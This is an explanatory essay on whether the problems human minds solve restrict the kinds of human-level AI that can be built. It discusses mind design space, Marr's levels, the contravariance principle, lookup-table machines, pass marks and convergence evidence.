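# Does solving the problems that human intelligence solves narrow the kinds of human-level AI that can be built?

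## What is the claim, and what is the space of possible minds?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do the broad range of mental work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or sorting photographs. Some researchers think such machines already exist, and others find the term too vague to say. Either way, how such a machine has to work internally is an open question. It might work roughly as a brain does, as today's language models do (programs that learn by predicting text), or in some way nobody has thought of.

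According to one argument, fewer kinds of human-level AI are possible than it seems. Human minds see, remember, plan, speak and reason, and each of these abilities solves a problem. A design that can't solve one of these problems can't have human-level intelligence, so each problem rules out some designs. On this view, only a few kinds of mind could solve all the problems that people can. A second version of the argument is that when researchers discover how people solve a problem, they learn something about how any mind would have to solve it, which rules out other designs.

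Recognising a cup from any angle is a small problem that rules out some designs but leaves several others. From the side, a cup is a rough rectangle with a loop attached. From straight above, it is a circle with a stub, and when the handle is turned to the back, the loop disappears. A machine that compares the incoming picture, dot by dot, with one stored photograph will therefore fail as soon as somebody turns the cup. Another machine could store a few hundred views of cups and look for the nearest match. A second could work out the object's three-dimensional shape and compare shapes, and a third could search for details that look much the same from most angles, such as the join between handle and wall. The claim is a conjecture that fewer designs will work, and that they will be more alike, when the same machine must also recognise cups of an unfamiliar make, pick them up, remember where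 it left them and talk about them. One strong form of this claim, called the contravariance principle, is that the harder the task, the fewer and more similar its solutions.

### The space of possible minds

The claim that few kinds of human-level AI can be built compares them with a larger set, the space of possible minds. This space contains all designs for systems that think, with human minds as one small region. The phrase goes back to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman noted that adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees and mice, and all of these from machines. Even two identical computers differ once they run different programs. He saw no use in looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without.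 He wrote that there are many divisions, and that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, later paired the space of designs with a space of requirements, which he called niches, and proposed studying which designs meet which requirements. In these terms, the narrowing claim is that the set of matching designs shrinks as requirements are added. Sloman expected many designs to match. He pointed out that many different architectures succeed in nature, and that comparing them usually yields a set of trade-offs rather than a yes or no. This is a difficulty for the claim, because a problem rules out a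 design only if someone chooses a pass mark, such as how many cups in a hundred the machine must get right, how quickly, and on how much energy.

The best-known picture of the space comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. His 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences, draws all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a sphere. The dot is surrounded by a region of minds that may be much smarter than people but are still persons in a familiar sense, then by everything such minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere is minds in general. Humans sit close together because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much and all share one brain architecture. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, because no comparable constraint applies to them.

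One counting argument is limited to minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such specifications, so the claim that all minds do X has about that many chances to be false, and the claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, reaches the same conclusion from a billion yes-or-no design choices, but adds that most designs might still share a property.

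This is less of a problem for the narrowing claim than it seems, in one respect, because Yudkowsky's warning concerns statements about all minds, and the claim is about the minds that pass certain tests. A statement about a restricted set can be true of every member however large the set is. For example, infinitely many programs add whole numbers correctly, and every one of them returns 4 for 2 plus 2. But the claim is false if "few" is read literally. Suppose a test is so severe that only one specification in 10<sup>100</sup> passes. That lowers the exponent, which was a trillion, by about 332. A thousand such tests, each equally severe on the survivors of the one before, lower it by about 332,000. So for the claim to have any chance of being true, it has to be about kinds of mind.

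Two minds can differ without differing in kind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014), a computer scientist, treats every mind as a program, which can be written as a string of binary digits and therefore as a whole number. He counts two minds as different if a single fact distinguishes them, and gives two proofs that the set of minds is infinite. In the first, he takes a mind with a favourite number N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite to N + 1, and repeats this forever. In the second, he adds a delay of one nanosecond after each step of the computation, then two, then three, and so on. Yet every mind in the first series recognises a cup in exactly the same way, and those in the second differ only in how long they take.

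Yampolskiy also mentions a more useful way to sort minds, which is to group them by the problems they can solve efficiently, as one branch of computer science does with machines. This is close to what the narrowing claim requires, but two minds that solve the same problems may have nothing in common internally.

### As able as a person, general, or like a person

In this claim, human-level AGI means a single artificial system that does at least as well as people across the broad range of mental tasks people handle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent version of such a standard. It divides human thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education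 the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A system might beat the median person on all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people.

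*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that "human-level" has no definite reference point, because there is no canonical set of human tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed budget of time or resources. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical definition. It is less damaging to the narrowing claim, but it still matters there, because each choice of bar picks out a different set of minds. A median bar admits every design that reaches the 99th percentile, along with others that don't. A machine that needs an hour to recognise a cup might qualify if speed doesn't count, but not if it does. (Burnell and colleagues leave speed outside their ten faculties, though they want evaluators to measure it.) Anyone who argues that few kinds of mind qualify therefore needs to specify the bar.

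It is generally agreed that an AI can match human ability at a task without being general. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, but it does only that task, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports a well-known scheme that classes it as very high in performance and narrow in scope. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also deny that people are general. They argue that evolution fitted humans to a limited set of tasks, and that people mistake this set for all possible tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but poor compared with a program that is no longer hard to write.

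Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, treats generality as a matter of degree. This is probably sensible, since humans can learn a far wider range of things than mice can but still can't learn to play chess as well as a machine.

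If people are specialists, even very broad ones, then the problems they solve are a peculiar collection that reflects the history of one species. A machine might be a strong general learner and still fail at something humans find easy for evolutionary reasons, such as reading a face. Another might solve every problem in the collection using a large set of special tricks. Requiring an AI to solve all these problems may therefore narrow the kinds that can be built, but not necessarily to those with general intelligence.

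Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define human-like intelligence as thinking the way humans do, by comparable processes, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as humans do. They are right that the two are logically independent, since a machine could match people using very different processes, or use human-like processes and perform badly. But that doesn't settle whether the two go together in practice. The definition of "fast swimmer" doesn't mention a streamlined body, yet tuna and dolphins both have one. The narrowing claim is worth discussing because it asserts a similar link, from performance to inner workings. It would become trivial if its defenders defined human-level intelligence as human-like. Yudkowsky complains of a similar move, when people declare that anything that works differently is by definition not a mind. Whether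 minds that match people would also share human goals is a separate and disputed question.

### Marr's three levels

Minds can be alike in some respects and different in others. The standard way to separate these respects comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision and who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe a thinking system. The top, or computational, level is the problem, meaning what the system achieves and why that is the right thing to achieve. The algorithmic level below it is the procedure, which includes the steps from input to output and the form in which the system holds information along the way. The bottom, or implementation, level is the physical machinery. The name "computational" misleads many readers, since that level has nothing to do with computers, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) renames it the behavioural level to avoid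 a clash of terms. Marr illustrated the levels with the flight of birds, a comparison that *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes up. A person who studies only feathers will not learn how birds stay in the air, because the explanation has to begin with aerodynamics.

For the cup, the problem is to take in a pattern of light and report whether a cup is there, whatever the angle. Using stored views is one procedure for solving it, and using three-dimensional shapes is another. The machinery that carries out the procedure might be neurons, a silicon chip or people working with pencil and paper. One problem can have several procedures, and one procedure can run on several kinds of machinery, so agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the level below. All machines that recognise cups agree at the top level, the problem, simply because they were grouped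 by that ability.

An example on the general intelligence page from If Anyone Builds It shows that the interesting narrowing would have to occur in procedures rather than machinery. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her usual places, such as the shop and the office, while Beth studies a map. As long as both drive only to their usual places, they solve the same problem by different procedures, and Alice may even be quicker. If they have to go somewhere new, Alice is stuck. This harder problem rules out her procedure but leaves the choice of machinery open, since Beth could carry her map in her head or on paper. The machine with its stored views of cups is in Alice's position, and how badly off it is depends on how much the new cups differ from the old ones.

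Two systems that solve the same problem can also appear to solve it in the same way. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* discusses systems that look as if they follow symbolic rules, such as the rules of a grammar or a programming language. A neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, can learn to approximate such a system closely. The rules then correctly describe the problem the network is solving, even though the network contains no explicit rules and uses a different kind of procedure. Finding that a person and a machine obey the same grammar therefore shows that they solve the same problem, but not yet that they use the same procedure.

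*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Allen Newell and John Anderson, two founders of the computational study of the mind, would each split Marr's middle level into the procedure and the fixed mental architecture that runs it, and that neural networks blur the border between procedure and machinery. How we divide and describe the levels affects how many kinds we count. If the procedure is described loosely, as "compare the input with something in memory", the stored-views machine and the shape machine are the same kind. A finer description separates them, and a still finer one separates two copies of the stored-views machine that hold different photographs. A defender of the claim can always get a small number by describing designs coarsely enough, so the description has to be fine enough to tell people something they did not already know from the problem itself.

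Cognitive scientists already rely on a weaker, related claim. Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe a strategy they find in Marr and in the psychologist Roger Shepard, which is to work out the ideal solution to an abstract problem and then use it to explain how people behave. This strategy assumes that a problem shapes the mind that solves it. The narrowing claim extends that assumption from people, who share a brain architecture, to machines that may have no architecture in common.

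### Two senses of "solving"

The phrase "once vision is solved" can mean that someone has built a machine that sees, or that someone has found out how people see. Sloman's 1996 paper separates these two standards of success. An engineer judges a design by its observable performance, including speed, running cost and accuracy. A biologist or psychologist wants the design to correspond to what goes on inside the organism, which is hard to establish. Sloman thought it silly to argue over which standard is correct, since they serve different ends. Either kind of success can come without the other. Chess programs beat Carlsen without explaining how he chooses a move, and someone could know a good deal about how the brain picks out a cup and still be unable to build anything that does it.

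The two senses play different roles in the argument. Building a machine that recognises cups proves that at least one artificial design can do so, but it does not rule out any other design. The requirement to recognise cups had already ruled out the designs that cannot, before anyone built anything. Likewise, discovering the human method gives a close description of one solution that was already known to exist, because people recognise cups. Concluding that other designs will not work requires an extra premise, that any solution must share the features of the human one. This may be true of some problems, but the premise needs its own support and is easy to assume without noticing.

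Knowing how humans solve problems could still matter a great deal to people who want to build AI. Subasioglu and Subasioglu complain that defining intelligence by outward performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build, and they turn to human cognition for a blueprint. Their claim is about where engineers should look for a design, not about which kinds of AI can exist.

### Three things that might narrow

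At least three things could be getting narrower. The first is the set of qualifying minds, which contains every design that would count as human-level AGI if it existed, whether or not anyone can build it. A design's membership depends on the bar for human-level AGI and on what the design would do, not on the date or what anyone knows.

The buildable minds are the qualifying minds that people could make with the knowledge, data, hardware and money of a given time. This set can be far smaller than the set of all qualifying minds, as the cup example shows. A machine could recognise cups by looking up each picture in a table that lists every possible picture with the right answer beside it. For black-and-white pictures of only 32 by 32 dots, the table would need 2<sup>1024</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. The observable universe contains something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody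 will ever build this machine, even though its design solves the problem. Yampolskiy makes the general point that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve anything by brute force, while real minds have to use short cuts. Sloman thought that assembling a software equivalent of an adult human brain might be possible in theory but not in practice, given limits on size, speed and energy.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) maps natural, artificial and hybrid systems and finds that they cluster, with large empty regions between them. One map covers systems without nervous systems, such as slime moulds and small machines made of living cells. The paper interprets the empty regions on this map as territory that evolution and engineering have not reached, and warns that current laboratory methods favour familiar materials. It also allows that physical constraints play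 a part. An empty region might therefore be impossible, hard to reach or merely untried, and the map alone does not show which. Distances on this map have no exact meaning either, because systems are placed only relative to one another.

The third candidate is uncertainty, the range of designs that people still think are possible. Evidence can narrow this range without changing which designs are actually possible. In 1996 Sloman judged that researchers knew too little about the space of architectures to choose one, or even a sub-class. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which Yampolskiy cites, shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. So nobody can sort all possible programs into those that recognise cups and those that don't, though people can prove things about particular programs, or about groups of programs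 they understand.

These three can change independently, and even in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory shows that people recognise cups from stored views. The set of designs able to recognise cups stays the same, but psychologists rule out some theories of human vision. Engineers may gain a design they could not have built before, which enlarges the set of buildable designs. Or they may all copy the human method and stop looking for others, so the machines they actually build become more alike even though many others were possible. Someone might describe several of these outcomes as "understanding vision has narrowed the field", but evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The following sections test the readings separately, beginning with how adding a problem affects the set of minds that qualify.

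## Does each added problem shrink the set of minds that qualify?

If a mind has to solve every problem on a list, adding a problem can never enlarge the set of minds that qualify. Suppose a thousand designs can recognise cups and a partly different thousand can remember where they put one. Only the designs in both groups can do both, so fewer than a thousand qualify, and perhaps far fewer. A third problem, such as talking about the cup, may remove more designs or none, but it can't bring back a design that has already failed. Each problem has a solution set, the designs that solve it well enough, and the minds that solve the whole list are the intersection of these sets.

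The narrowing claim rests on this logic, which is true but weak. An added problem might rule out no designs, and it doesn't follow that the remaining designs resemble each other.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use a version of the argument to explain why different neural networks seem to encode pictures and text in increasingly similar ways. They propose that fewer representations (internal ways of encoding an input) are competent for a longer list of tasks than for a shorter one. Logic alone guarantees only that there are no more, and only if the longer list includes everything on the shorter one. Otherwise, the longer list could leave more designs. For example, more designs may well be able to tell black from white, loud from quiet and hot from cold than to translate a novel. But Huh and colleagues offer their statement as a hypothesis, and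 it is plausible for the varied and difficult tasks that AI developers add.

### The contravariance principle

The best-known form of the argument comes from *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. They wanted to explain why some neural networks that had learned only to label photographs, without any brain data, could predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, which was a surprising result. Their explanation is that recognising objects is so demanding that evolution and engineers had few ways to do it. Their more general claim, the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have smaller sets of solutions.

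They compare sorting real photographs into a thousand kinds of object with telling two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. Many different kinds of network could tell the shapes apart. If one shape is larger, for instance, a network could just count the dark pixels. That shortcut is useless for photographs, where the same dog may be near or far, lit from either side, or half hidden by a sofa.

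Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B. This follows from the definition alone, and they call their principle a tautology.

The definition leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. Neither playing chess nor recognising cups is harder than the other, for example, because a program built for one can't do the other. Even the example of the photographs and the shapes fits only loosely. A network that gives every picture one of a thousand labels may have no label for a triangle, in which case it solves the "harder" task but fails the easier one until someone retrains its last step. The definition works best when one task contains the other, as when a machine must recognise cups and also pick them up. The narrowing claim relies on this kind of case, since each time a problem is added, the new list contains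 the old one.

To learn anything from the principle, one has to know that a task is hard without first counting its solutions. Cao and Yamins point to the history of computer vision, in which researchers tried many designs that failed before they found some that worked. This is good evidence that solutions are rare among the designs people tried, but weaker evidence that only a few kinds exist. One also has to say which designs are in the comparison. Cao and Yamins hold the general layout of the network fixed and ask how many settings of it solve the task, so their conclusion doesn't automatically extend to minds with other layouts. (Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, concede that the original principle left difficulty and the size of the solution set without a mathematical definition, and they prove theorems for particular networks with a definition of difficulty added.)

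Removing designs from a set can leave the remaining ones less alike on average. Imagine five designs placed along a line according to how they work, at the marks 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The average distance between two of them is 4.4. If a new problem removes the three in the middle, the two that remain are 10 apart. Cao and Yamins use the word "dispersion" for both the size of a solution set and its variety, but the tautology establishes only the claim about size. To show that variety also falls, they need the further claim that success at a hard task requires the right parts in the right arrangement, so any two solutions will share them. They compare this to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals and look alike in the ways that matter for swimming. The further claim may well be true of vision, though it isn't a tautology.

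In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 small networks that carry information forward from one moment to the next. The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a given frequency, and keep track of a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points. When they made a task harder, for example by adding channels, the networks' activity over time became more alike on all four tasks. But their connection strengths became less alike, even after Huang and colleagues allowed for units that do the same job but are numbered differently. They think this is partly because harder tasks push networks further from their random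 starting points.

Huang and colleagues present the results as support for the contravariance principle, and the results for network activity do support it. But Cao and Yamins defined dispersion in terms of a network's parameters, which include its connection strengths, and the results for connection strengths count against the principle. A defender can reply that connection strengths don't matter as long as the activity they produce is similar. This seems reasonable, but it means that whether harder tasks have more similar solutions depends on what one compares.

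### Sixteen situations

A small example shows what problems can and can't determine. Suppose a "mind" receives four yes-or-no facts about an object: whether it is hollow, has a handle, has a flat base and fits in one hand. These facts can combine in 16 ways, and for each combination the mind answers yes or no to "Is this a cup?" A full record of its answers is a table with 16 rows. Since each row can hold either answer, there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible tables.

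The first problem is to answer correctly about hollow objects with handles. These objects can have either kind of base and be either size, so the problem fixes four rows and leaves 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, tables. A second problem, about solid objects without handles, fixes four other rows and leaves 256. A third problem, about solid objects without handles that fit in one hand, still leaves 256 because the second problem has already fixed its answers.

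| Problem | Rows newly fixed | Tables left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65,536 |
| Hollow objects with handles | 4 | 4,096 |
| Solid objects without handles | 4 | 256 |
| Small solid objects without handles | 0 | 256 |

The number of problems people solve is therefore a poor guide to how much those problems narrow the set of minds that qualify. Recognising a mug may be nearly the same problem as recognising a cup, but following an argument probably isn't. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that neural networks' representations converge when their tasks are diverse and together cover everything in the underlying data.

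Networks trained on the same world may come to represent it similarly even if they share no tasks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), the "world" was the coordinates of 5,075 cities, and models learned up to seven geometric tasks about them. Models that each learned a different single task represented the cities differently, but models that learned several tasks represented them similarly, even when two models had no task in common. Intersecting sets of solutions can't explain this, because two lists with no shared problem need not have similar solutions. The similarity presumably arose because all seven tasks depend on the same map. This gives the narrowing claim some support, since many human abilities also concern one shared world, although a map of cities is far simpler than that world.

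In the 16-row example, no table would qualify if one problem required "yes" in a row where another required "no". Problems that the same person can solve never conflict like this, because that person's mind solves them all.

Suppose further problems fix the last eight rows. Only one table remains, so behaviour can't be narrowed any further, but an unlimited number of programs produce that table. One stores the 16 answers and looks them up. Another might ignore the handle and answer "yes" whenever the object is hollow, flat-based and small, if the correct answers follow that rule. Each also has endless variants, like Yampolskiy's minds with added delays. Adding more problems that specify only the right answers can't distinguish between these programs, because they all get every answer right.

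*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task, with the same measure of error, developed different internal structures that turned inputs into outputs in the same way. In most training runs, though, the units behind one of the rhythms, called theta, stayed relatively independent of the rest. So networks trained on the same task can share some parts of a mechanism and differ in others, whether the shared parts result from the task or the training method.

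### Limits on size and time

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described an extreme version of the lookup program. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour where one side's replies are all sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation from the list that begins with that sentence and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and types its fourth.

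This machine would talk for an hour as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He argues that the same method would work for a robot that sees and acts. If its senses have finite resolution, as a digital camera does, it can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, and programmers could in principle prepare a response to each.

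Such a robot passes every behavioural test of limited length, so adding problems to the list can't remove it from the intersection, but its size can rule it out. Block considers the objection that there might be 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation might take 100 of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. Every further sentence multiplies the total by another 10<sup>15</sup>. Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. This is fair for his purpose, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample refutes a definition. But logical possibility doesn't show that anyone could build the machine.

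In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation in the physical universe, based on how much information space and time can store and transmit. He reported in a 2015 blog post on the "blockhead" argument that the limit is no more than a few seconds.

Block mentions that the machine could save memory by storing shared openings only once, using a vocabulary of 850 words, or falling back on stock remarks. He concedes that these methods only postpone the explosion in the table's size. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) insists that a true table program must be exhaustive and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is also sensible for counting kinds of mind, because a small table with enough clever tricks is a different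 mechanism from a large table.

Arithmetic is a clearer example than conversation. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque considers a person who must add twenty numbers of ten digits each. A book listing every possible sum would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far too many to exist. But a short book could explain how to add a column and carry the remainder, and a person who learned to follow it could add. Levesque concludes that some behaviour is impossible without the right mental qualities. This holds only because size is limited, since the enormous book would also work if paper were unlimited.

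This suggests a better version of the narrowing claim, in which problems and limits together rule out designs. Storing all the answers to the 16-row problem takes only 16 bits, so a memory limit rules out no interesting designs there. If the mind received 300 yes-or-no facts instead of four, the table would be too large to store, like the table of every 32-by-32 picture, but the rule "hollow, flat-based and small" would be as short as before. As problems accumulate under a fixed limit, designs that memorise the answers no longer qualify, and the remaining designs must exploit some regularity in the problems. This does narrow the possible mechanisms, and it is probably the strongest result that the intersection argument can establish without experiments.

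More than one mechanism still qualifies. Block describes Martians whose conversation, films and scholarly articles are as good as ours, but whose minds work as if an engineer had made a series of different choices. One species might reason directly with sentences of ordinary language, while the other might first translate them into a logical notation, which makes the reasoning simpler but adds the work of translating. Neither needs an impossibly large memory. Block also imagines a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. Such a computer might be impossible for other reasons, but unlike a lookup table, it wouldn't have to grow with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly.

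Much depends on the limit one chooses, because different limits can favour quite different designs. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses networks that have to recall a stimulus. If connections are penalised, the best network uses a single simple pattern of connections, with the stimulus, input and output all lined up along it. If activity is penalised, the best network spreads the stimulus across many patterns and briefly amplifies it. A limit can also be too strict. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as averting an explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block points out that if this means avoiding the explosion entirely, people might not count as intelligent, since human brains may only delay it for long enough.

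Cao and Yamins suggest that making a network smaller is another way to constrain it. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks came out more alike in connections, activity and behaviour when they held constant how strongly the networks adapted to the task. Both claims can be true. A larger network can usually do everything a smaller one can and more, so it has more possible solutions, but training is more likely to produce some of them than others. Huh and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks. In that case, two networks may resemble each other because of their training, even though the problem allows many alternatives.

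### Pass marks

The intersection argument applies only if a mind must solve every problem, and most exams can be passed with some failures. Ten problems that a mind either passes or fails give 1,024 patterns of success and failure, only one of which has ten passes. If eight passes are enough, 56 patterns qualify (45 with two failures, 10 with one and 1 with none). One qualifying mind might then be unable to plan or speak, and another unable to see or remember. They would share only six of the ten abilities, and a feature that minds need only for planning could be missing from the first.

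The same thing happens within a single problem. On a test of telling cups from other objects in 100 pictures, only one pattern of right and wrong answers gives a perfect score, while about 79 million patterns give a score of 95 or higher.

Average scores cause a worse difficulty, because an added problem can then enlarge the set. If the bar is an average of 80, a mind that averages 79 across ten problems fails. But if it scores 100 on an eleventh, its average rises to 80.9 and it passes. The same can happen under any standard that lets strengths make up for weaknesses, including a single overall percentage like the one *A Definition of AGI* proposes. Anyone arguing from intersection should therefore require a separate pass for every ability.

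A very high bar has the opposite problem, because if no human meets it, humans no longer prove that any mind can. Suppose a system must reach the 99th percentile of human performance on each of ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would manage it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real proportion would be higher, but possibly nobody alive would pass.

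### How much of the space is gone?

People sometimes say that a few hard problems exclude most possible minds. This has a clear meaning for the 65,536 tables, because one can count each table once. The first two problems left 256 of them, or 0.4 per cent. But counting shows no reduction for programs, because there are infinitely many both before the first problem and after the last, and the remaining ones can be paired one to one with the original collection.

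To say "most" about an infinite collection, we have to choose how much weight each part gets. Even for the tables, two sets of weights can give different answers, and neither has to be a mistake. Suppose an engineer gives a quarter of the weight to the mind that always answers "yes" and a quarter to the one that always answers "no", because these are the easiest to make, and spreads the other half evenly over all 65,536 tables. If every table counts equally, a problem that requires "yes" in four situations leaves one table in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Under the engineer's weights, it leaves about 28 per cent of the total weight.

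Huh and colleagues write that the volume of suitable representations shrinks as tasks accumulate, but measuring volume raises the same difficulty. Suppose a design has a dial that runs from 0 to 1 and works only above 0.9, so a tenth of its range is good. If someone relabels each setting with the square of its number, the machine stays the same and the dial still runs from 0 to 1, but it now works above 0.81, so 19 per cent of its range is good.

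Weighting each design by the chance that a real search would find it does have a practical meaning. "Most of the space is gone" then means that an attempt to solve all the problems will nearly always fail. This is testable, and it's probably true for hard problems. But the chance depends on who is searching, with what tools and how much money, so it concerns the minds that people can build at a given time more than the set of minds that qualify.

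### Finding the same solution twice

Nobody can inspect the whole set of qualifying minds, so people have to infer what it contains from the few working systems they know. They can use Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, to work out how much this evidence should shift the odds between two rival hypotheses. They multiply the odds in favour of one hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, divided by its probability if the rival were true.

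Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two hypotheses about vision. Either only one kind of solution works, or ten kinds work equally well and a search is equally likely to find any of them. If neuroscientists then discover which kind people use, the odds should stay even. People can see, so under either hypothesis they had to be using a kind that works, and neither hypothesis made any particular kind more likely than another.

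Now a second system, developed independently, turns out to use the same kind. This match was certain if only one kind works, but had a one in ten chance if ten kinds work. The odds that only one kind works therefore rise from even to 10 to 1, and the researcher should be about 91 per cent confident of it. A third independent system that used the same kind would raise this to 99 per cent, while one that worked just as well using a different kind would reduce it to zero.

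If the engineers copied the human solution, the match was certain under both hypotheses, so the researcher should stay at 50 per cent. Many real cases fall between copying and independent search. If there is an even chance that the engineers copied or searched independently, the probability of a match is 55 per cent when ten kinds work. The researcher's confidence that only one kind works then rises to just 65 per cent or so.

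The independence of the known systems therefore matters. Cao and Yamins say that evolution and computer vision reached similar solutions by independent paths. The networks that best predicted brain activity, they note, came from researchers who wanted to win image-labelling contests and knew little neuroscience. But they also admit that those researchers may have used models descended from the work, decades earlier, of people with ideas from neuroscience, which would make the similarity partly a result of copying. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI in general. Researchers often aim to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips, so their systems may converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

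The assumption that all ten kinds are equally easy to find is also doubtful. Suppose ten kinds work but nine searches in ten end at the same one. Two independent searches will then agree about 81 per cent of the time, and a match raises confidence that only one kind works from 50 per cent to only 55 per cent. Cao and Yamins allow that something similar may have happened in evolution, with animals all sharing one solution through historical accident although others would have worked. Agreement between independent systems is good evidence about which solutions searches tend to find, but weaker evidence that no others exist. Anyone who suspects that others do exist would do better to look for a system that works differently, since one clear example would prove it.

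## What must any mind that handles these problems contain?

Each added problem can rule out designs, but the designs that remain don't necessarily have anything in common. To show that they do, someone has to identify a part or an ability that all of them must have. Some researchers think about what human-level tasks demand and list the requirements. Others prove theorems, which apply even to designs that nobody has thought of, but so far concern simple agents in simple worlds.

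### Requirements from reflection

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) starts from eight characteristics of the agent, its tasks and its environment. For example, the environment is complex and changing, other agents affect what happens, tasks can be new, and the agent has limited computing power. The paper then lists twelve requirements for the agent's architecture, meaning the overall organisation of its mind. Among other things, the agent must take on new tasks without reprogramming, hold beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives, keep learning, and contain a symbol system. Both lists come, with small changes, from *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010), which derived the requirements from the characteristics.

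Suppose a machine has to fetch a cup from a kitchen that it can't see and that other people also use. It needs some belief about the unseen cup, and it has to revise that belief when it hears someone washing up. This argument is fairly strong because it is based on the task rather than on how people think. But it depends on how well the machine has to perform. If speed didn't count, a machine with no such beliefs could do well enough by searching the whole house every time.

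It is less certain that such a mind must contain a symbol system, because a neural network can imitate symbolic rules without containing any. If such a network doesn't count as having a symbol system, then one is probably not necessary. If it does count, the requirement implies little about the network's architecture.

Laird and Wray called their requirements hypotheses and assumed that meeting all of them wouldn't guarantee human-level intelligence. Their original list included a fixed structure for all tasks, but within two years Adams and colleagues replaced that requirement because a system might change its own structure dramatically as it develops. They expected more changes to the list and thought that each school of AI research would probably write a slightly different one.

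Lists like these can present a human feature as a necessary one. Adams and colleagues order their milestones by child development, from an infant's reaching and grasping to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The tasks don't require that order, though it is convenient for arranging tests. Language models, for example, learned to reason about hypothetical events without first learning to reach or grasp.

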